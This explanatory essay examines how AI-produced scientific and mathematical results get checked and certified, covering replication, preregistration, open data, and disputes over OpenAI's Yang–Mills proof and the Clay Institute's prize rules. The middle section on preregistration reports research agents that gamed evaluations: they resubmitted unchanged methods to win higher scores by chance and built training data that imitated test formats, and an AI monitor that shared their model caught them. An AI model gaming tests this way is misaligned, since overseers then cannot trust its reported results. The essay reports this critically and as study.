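The main obstacle is the resources that replication requires. The SCORE researchers had 1,500 papers eligible for replication, but started on only 198 and finished 164. By contrast, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted 200 million structures, and Mo asks which of them will ever be tested by experiment. Such tests are still needed, because when researchers compared a later version's predictions with 74 known structures of one family of receptors, the predictions captured the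 overall shapes but often misplaced the molecules that bind to the receptors.

Researchers have to choose which findings to replicate. The SCORE researchers began with a random sample of studies, but had to leave some out because replicating them was too expensive or nobody was available to do it. Nobody knows whether those studies would have replicated more or less often than the rest. A random sample of a single AI system's findings would be informative if researchers could afford to try replicating every finding in the sample. If they tried 50 findings chosen at random from 1,000 and 20 held up, about 40% of the rest probably would too, give or take 14 percentage points.

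This estimate would apply only to findings by that system, which weakens the case for ignoring a finding's source. Researchers should ignore the source when they judge the outcome of a replication, but a system's record is some of the best evidence they have when they decide what to replicate, or what to believe before a replication is done.

Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence if the researchers work in the same way. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators become more confident in each other's results while their confirmations become less independent. SCORE suggests that this effect has limits, because about half of the replications failed even though the researchers used the original materials where they could. But AI systems may make the problem worse. For sycophancy, 98%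 of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed took the same basic approach, and for power-seeking, 95% did. The agents had read the same survey of the literature and could see each other's results, so some similarity is unsurprising. Laboratories that use the same model to design their replications could end up with similar designs and correlated errors.

Replication can also mislead when whoever produces a result knows how others will test it. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. In ten cases, agents also tried to create training data that imitated a test's format. Repeating the same test would confirm such a result every time. A useful replication needs questions or data that the system has not seen, and people have to keep making new ones because developers use existing tests to improve their systems.

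The argument is right that replication is a powerful test of whether an effect exists, and that it works equally well whoever found the effect. But calling it the best check goes too far. It would not reveal that quiet streets were behind the cycle-lane result, and it can't show whether Claude found ART by itself. It is also usually the most expensive check, so it makes sense to read and rerun the code first.

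### Plans made in advance and data open to all

Before seeing the data, researchers who *preregister* a study deposit a dated plan for what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then tell a planned test from the best of many attempts. Tyner and colleagues preregistered their replications and had the plans reviewed in advance, which makes their results more credible. They did not test whether preregistered studies replicate more often than others.

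An analysis plan helps only if readers can be sure that it came before the results. An agent could analyse a public dataset a thousand times in an evening and then register the plan that worked. Chen and colleagues used software to prevent something similar, with rules stricter than most human researchers follow. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any result, and the system then locked the text. An AI monitor compared the description with the code, and the scoring program rejected any method that had not passed this check.

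Even so, the monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A plan made in advance doesn't prevent this, because the plan stays the same each time, but a public count of all attempts would reveal it. The true number of cases may be higher, since the monitor that confirmed them ran on the same model as the agents.

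Open data make it possible to check an analysis. Of the journals in SCORE's sample, 27% required authors to share data in 2018 and 52% did in 2025. The high success rate for papers with shared data and code does not prove that sharing makes authors more accurate, because careful authors may be more willing to share. The study of economics and political science found no relationship between robustness and data availability. Duede and Evans warn that the first good dataset can become the standard and crowd out alternatives, which is a reason to collect more datasets but not to keep existing ones private.

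For research by AI agents, Mo wants authors to also publish the model's version, prompts and settings, and to report how much the results vary between runs. Companies sometimes change a model without notice, so another researcher may be unable to rerun the agent later. Many findings can still be checked without it. Someone checking the cycle-lane analysis, for example, needs the code and the accident records but not the agent. The prompts matter when the claim is about the AI system itself. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the precise prompts behind their enzyme search. Another laboratory can study ART without those prompts, but it cannot tell how much guidance Claude received.

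## Who may declare a result established

Most people who use a result never rerun the code or compile the proof, but rely on it once somebody they trust has declared it settled. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this step *certification* in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). Researchers submit a finding, and their community decides whether to admit it to public knowledge, the stock of claims that others may rely on without rechecking the evidence. A certified claim need only be close enough to the truth, and likely enough, for how people will use it, so a claim about a drug's side effects may need stronger evidence than one about the diet of an extinct bird. Kitcher also thought that outsiders should be able to see how the community decides and to accept its method.

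Journals and drug regulators have settled procedures for declaring a result established, but nobody has agreed who should certify a theorem that an AI company announces on its website. A certifier should at least be competent to judge the particular claim, independent of whoever produced it, open about the grounds for the verdict, and willing to withdraw it. Competence and independence overlap with the evidence that Goldman recommended to laypeople choosing between experts. The other two matter because competent, honest people still make mistakes, which others can find only if the grounds are public. A certifier who fails one of these tests may still be right, but outsiders have less reason to rely on the verdict.

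### Competent to judge which claim

The mathematicians behind First Proof, the 2026 experiment with ten unpublished research problems, were about as qualified to judge the answers as anyone could be. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), each of them contributed a question from their own current research and had already solved it. This familiarity helped in early trials. Lauren Williams of Harvard noticed that one response answered a closely related question instead of hers, which a less specialised reader might have missed. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, found that a model explained the easy steps in detail but wrote very little about the crux of the argument.

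Williams divides mathematical research into finding a big question, breaking it into tractable smaller ones, and solving those. First Proof examined only the solving, because that is the easiest part to measure, and the organisers left out questions that needed pictures or answers longer than five pages. Independent experts accepted AI solutions to seven of the ten problems, but their verdicts certified only those proofs and not a general ability to do research.

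In 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil mistook published solutions to Erdős problems for new ones. He needed to know the literature, but he seems to have relied on the website that lists the problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reported. OpenAI's staff had treated Bloom's note about what he personally knew as confirmation that the problems were unsolved.

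On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that *Yang–Mills theory* exists as rigorous mathematics. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Such a proof is one part of a million-dollar problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem also asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles (the *mass gap*). A committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, assessed OpenAI's claim. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) gives the other members as Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who co-founded the Clay Institute.

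On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof. This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but it makes the result depend on whether the formal statement is the right one.

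Peter Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argued that it is not. Woit teaches mathematics at Columbia University and often criticises hype in theoretical physics. He pointed out that the official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes *weak existence* unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap. Roughly, mathematicians try to construct the theory as the limit of a sequence of simpler approximations, and a *compactness* argument can show that some of the approximations approach a limit without showing what the limit is like. For example, the terms of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay within fixed bounds, so some selection of them must converge, but one selection converges to 1 and another to −1.

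Woit thinks OpenAI has proved only this weak kind of existence. If he is right, even flawless Lean code would leave part of the prize problem unsolved. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which is compatible with Woit's objection because a result can be important without meeting the prize's conditions. The committee was unusually well placed to rule on Woit's objection because one of its members had helped write those conditions.

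### Independent of the producer

None of First Proof's organisers had ties to AI companies. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had declined an invitation to write test problems, which can pay about $5,000 each, because he wanted an independent public effort. But the organisers hoped to counter exaggerated talk of AI "solving" mathematics, and a judge who expects AI to fail may be too strict. To limit this risk, they posted their own solutions in encrypted form at the start and set a date for releasing them, so they could not quietly change what counted as a correct answer. If a model found a different proof, however, somebody still had to judge it on its merits.

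OpenAI partly chose its own judges for the Yang–Mills proof. It asked Gross to form and lead an expert group, and he recruited the other four members. There is no sign that any of them was dishonest, but a company that picks the chair can pick someone likely to be sympathetic, and that person may know mostly sympathetic colleagues. Douglas had already welcomed the release of the 722 manuscripts as the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, Infobae reported. He may well be right, but the same verdict would have been more credible from a committee appointed by a learned society.

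OpenAI decided without an outside judge which results in the 722 manuscripts were significant enough to publish. It consulted the advisory group AGMAI about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to IBTimes Australia. Readers could easily mistake this consultation for an endorsement.

Critics of a result can also have a stake in it. Demis Hassabis called Weil's Erdős announcement "embarrassing", but he runs Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI. Bloom had less to gain, and anyone could confirm his correction by reading the older papers.

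### Grounds that others can examine

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI at first gave the Yang–Mills proof only to the committee, whose members said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Woit noted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that AGMAI called for immediate release. The committee published the Lean code with its verdict in November, and within hours others were using AI agents to reconstruct a written proof from the code. About a month after the announcement, the committee also released the 1,147 pages, acknowledging the controversy.

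The committee members defended the delay. OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and they felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. They compared this to screening by arXiv's moderators. In the comments on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a reader objected that the moderators do not post extraordinary titles and abstracts while holding back the papers. The objection seems right. Checking a claim before anyone announces it protects readers, but OpenAI had already announced this one, and outsiders had nothing to test it against.

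OpenAI had also claimed a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Outsiders could test this claim once the committee released the manuscript. Woit said he could now confirm his earlier guess that the manuscript's theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. He also called the committee's assessments of this claim highly incomplete.

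OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, more than people could use. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae. That would have given readers about 300 formally proved main results to start with.

### Ready to withdraw

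OpenAI did fairly well on this test in October 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, it attached a note explaining the gap to each of the three manuscripts it withdrew over a sign error, and said it would withdraw any others that could not be fixed. A reader who opens a withdrawn manuscript can therefore see what went wrong. A year earlier, Weil and his colleagues had admitted their mistake about the Erdős problems but deleted most of their posts, so someone who came back to check the original claim would have found nothing.

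OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the audit found it, readers can expect the company to find at least some of the errors in the hundreds of results that have no Lean proof, but if outside experts did, future corrections depend on unpaid specialists coming across those errors by chance.

The Yang–Mills committee changed its mind about secrecy, but nobody knows yet whether it would withdraw a verdict. Woit also wanted its members to say publicly that OpenAI's press release was misleading. If he is right, they arguably should, because a company can use an expert's approval of a narrow claim to advertise a broader one.

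### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

The Clay Institute takes much longer to reach a verdict. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains rules that its board adopted in September 2018, and Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* still presented them as current in late November 2026. The institute will consider a solution only if:

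1. a qualifying outlet has published it, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute
2. at least two years have passed since then
3. the global mathematics community has generally accepted it.

Nobody can submit a solution to the institute or ask it to recognise one. The institute expects that it could not miss a plausible solution. To judge whether a solution is generally accepted, it may consider the number and quality of the publications, conferences and awards that have dealt with the solution. If it then decides that the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts on the problem.

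A mathematician's reputation is not enough to establish a result. In the month when the board adopted the rules, Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his time, presented a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018). Other mathematicians did not accept it. Grigori Perelman, the only person to have won a prize so far, posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture as preprints and did not publish it in a refereed journal. The institute announced his prize in March 2010, and he declined it. The present rules allow for such a case, because the institute can relax its requirements for a publication outlet if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

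The institute does well on competence, and also on independence, since no producer can commission a verdict from it. It is less open, because its deliberations normally stay confidential for fifty years and solvers have no right to an explanation. The rules also let it reconsider a refusal but don't provide for revoking a prize. The wait before an award partly makes up for both weaknesses, because by then the evidence has been published and other mathematicians have had at least two years to find an error.

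For Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the two years have probably not begun. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account as of December 2026. If a journal published one in mid-2027, the institute could not award the prize before mid-2029. Publishing the Lean code would not normally start the two years, because the code has no editorial board or referees, though the institute could use its discretion.

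Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". In early December, Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* quoted him as saying that talks were continuing and the institute had not yet decided. International Business Times reported that any award would have to wait for formal verification. The rules contain no such condition, and the Lean and Mathlib organisations had already certified the proof in November, so it is unclear what remains to be done.

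The institute may also have to decide who solved the problem. The rules do not mention AI, as Port points out in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, and they allow a prize to go to one person or several. On the day Alpöge released his proof, two researchers released a 940-page proof they had worked on for twelve years without AI. If their proof is correct and a journal publishes it before his, they could become eligible first. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof would not qualify even if everyone accepted it, because the institute considers only complete solutions.

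### Correct before anyone understands it

Other mathematicians do not need to wait until 2029 to use the Riemann hypothesis. Many papers prove theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Anyone who has good reason to believe the hypothesis has equally good reason to believe those conclusions, however the hypothesis was proved. Ken Ono described this effect long before Alpöge's proof, in Science News' *Here's why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis*: "many results that are believed to be true will be known to be true".

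For example, mathematicians estimate the number of primes below x with a formula called the logarithmic integral. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than

√x · ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is 10⁴⁰, the estimate is about 1.1 × 10³⁸ and the error is below 3.7 × 10²⁰, so the estimate is right to about 17 digits. Nobody could count that many primes. A mathematician who uses Schoenfeld's bound relies on his argument and on the truth of the hypothesis, but needs to understand none of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

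William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not just to accumulate theorems. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. Early in his career, he proved theorems about *foliations*, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians soon began to avoid the subject. They thought he was finishing it off, although he believed that plenty of interesting work remained.

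AI may be having a similar effect. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers have had little time to adapt. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Terence Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which people use to explore the surrounding area rather than as destinations. He argued that mathematicians can learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the final solution. He said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone is now harming the long-term health of mathematics.

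James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" to see the Riemann hypothesis solved, though AI's role in the proof left him a little dissatisfied. He also pointed out that nobody understood all of it yet. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates of the University of Bath wants journals to ask whether a result deepens understanding as well as whether the argument works.

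One can accept all of this and still consider the theorem established. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, goes further and asks whether a theorem that nobody can understand counts as proven. It can under Kitcher's definition, because certification concerns what others may rely on, and people can rely on a statement without understanding its proof. Mathematicians already rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof no one person has ever mastered.

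To rely on a theorem, people do need to understand its statement. Mathematicians had examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it, but they still disagree about what kind of existence OpenAI has proved for Yang–Mills theory. People need to understand a proof when they want to reuse its methods, for instance to extend Alpöge's result to wider families of functions. It therefore makes sense to certify a theorem as soon as its statement and proof pass the checks, and to record separately whether anyone understands the proof.

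### Learned societies and separate certificates

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026) would give learned societies a larger role. Sixteen researchers drafted it over eight months after a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, according to The Indian Express. The declaration warns that AI systems produce unreliable arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, and that people often announce results in press releases or blog posts without a paper. It says that individual mathematicians should disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for the correctness of their work, and that professional organisations should "actively prepare to become involved if major mathematical results are claimed using unconventional means".

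This is good advice, because a learned society has competent members and is more independent than a committee the producer has convened. Societies can also act quickly. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. But the society gave no verdict, writing only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". To reach a verdict, it would need specialists with weeks to spare, money to pay them and access to the full proof. The recommendations reported in the press do not specify where these would come from, and a company in a hurry can still appoint its own committee.

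Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, propose a change to journals instead. They argue that publication has always certified two things at once: that the knowledge holds and that a human made it. They want reviewers to judge quality as they do now, whoever or whatever did the work, and then to grade the contribution separately:

- *Category A*: the best AI system available at the time of submission could have produced it.
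- *Category B*: it needed human judgement at identifiable stages.
- *Category C*: its central idea went against the field's consensus in a way that AI systems cannot yet reliably manage.

Suppose an AI system finds that the link between social media use and depressive symptoms is weaker among teenagers in some cultures than in others. Reporting the difference would be Category A. It would be Category B if a researcher realised that some of these teenagers might be less willing to admit to symptoms, and redirected the study to find out. Lu and colleagues' example of Category C is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which dropped the step-by-step processing that most researchers thought essential.

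To help reviewers grade papers, an independent body would regularly run the best AI systems on agreed problems, and journals would publish the top results in reserved slots. An advantage is that the grades would not depend on authors' honesty about using AI. Lu and colleagues cite research that found explicit disclosure in only about 0.1% of 75,000 papers, although 70% of journals required it.

Separating the two certificates is sensible. Volunteers could certify the Riemann proof within a day, while the Clay Institute may take years to decide how much of it was Alpöge's own work. But the framework leaves quality checks to ordinary peer review, which misses many serious errors. Lu and colleagues tested their framework on two invented submissions and assumed both papers were sound, so their trial can't show how often the framework would certify a wrong paper.

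The grades would also be hard to defend in a dispute. If someone challenged a Category C grade, for example over a prize, the journal would run the best AI system on the evidence available when the author submitted the paper. The grade would stand if the system failed to produce the result. But a single failure would prove little, because a system that finds the result in one run out of ten needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The system must also never have seen the disputed paper, so somebody would have to keep old models available for years.

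The companies that announced the most striking results of 2026 also owned the best systems, which outsiders could not use. Lu and colleagues would require companies to disclose when their internal systems are much better than the ones they enter in the benchmark, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether they complied. A journal could separate the two certificates without grading anyone. One note would state who checked which claims, and another would state what the people and the AI systems each did.
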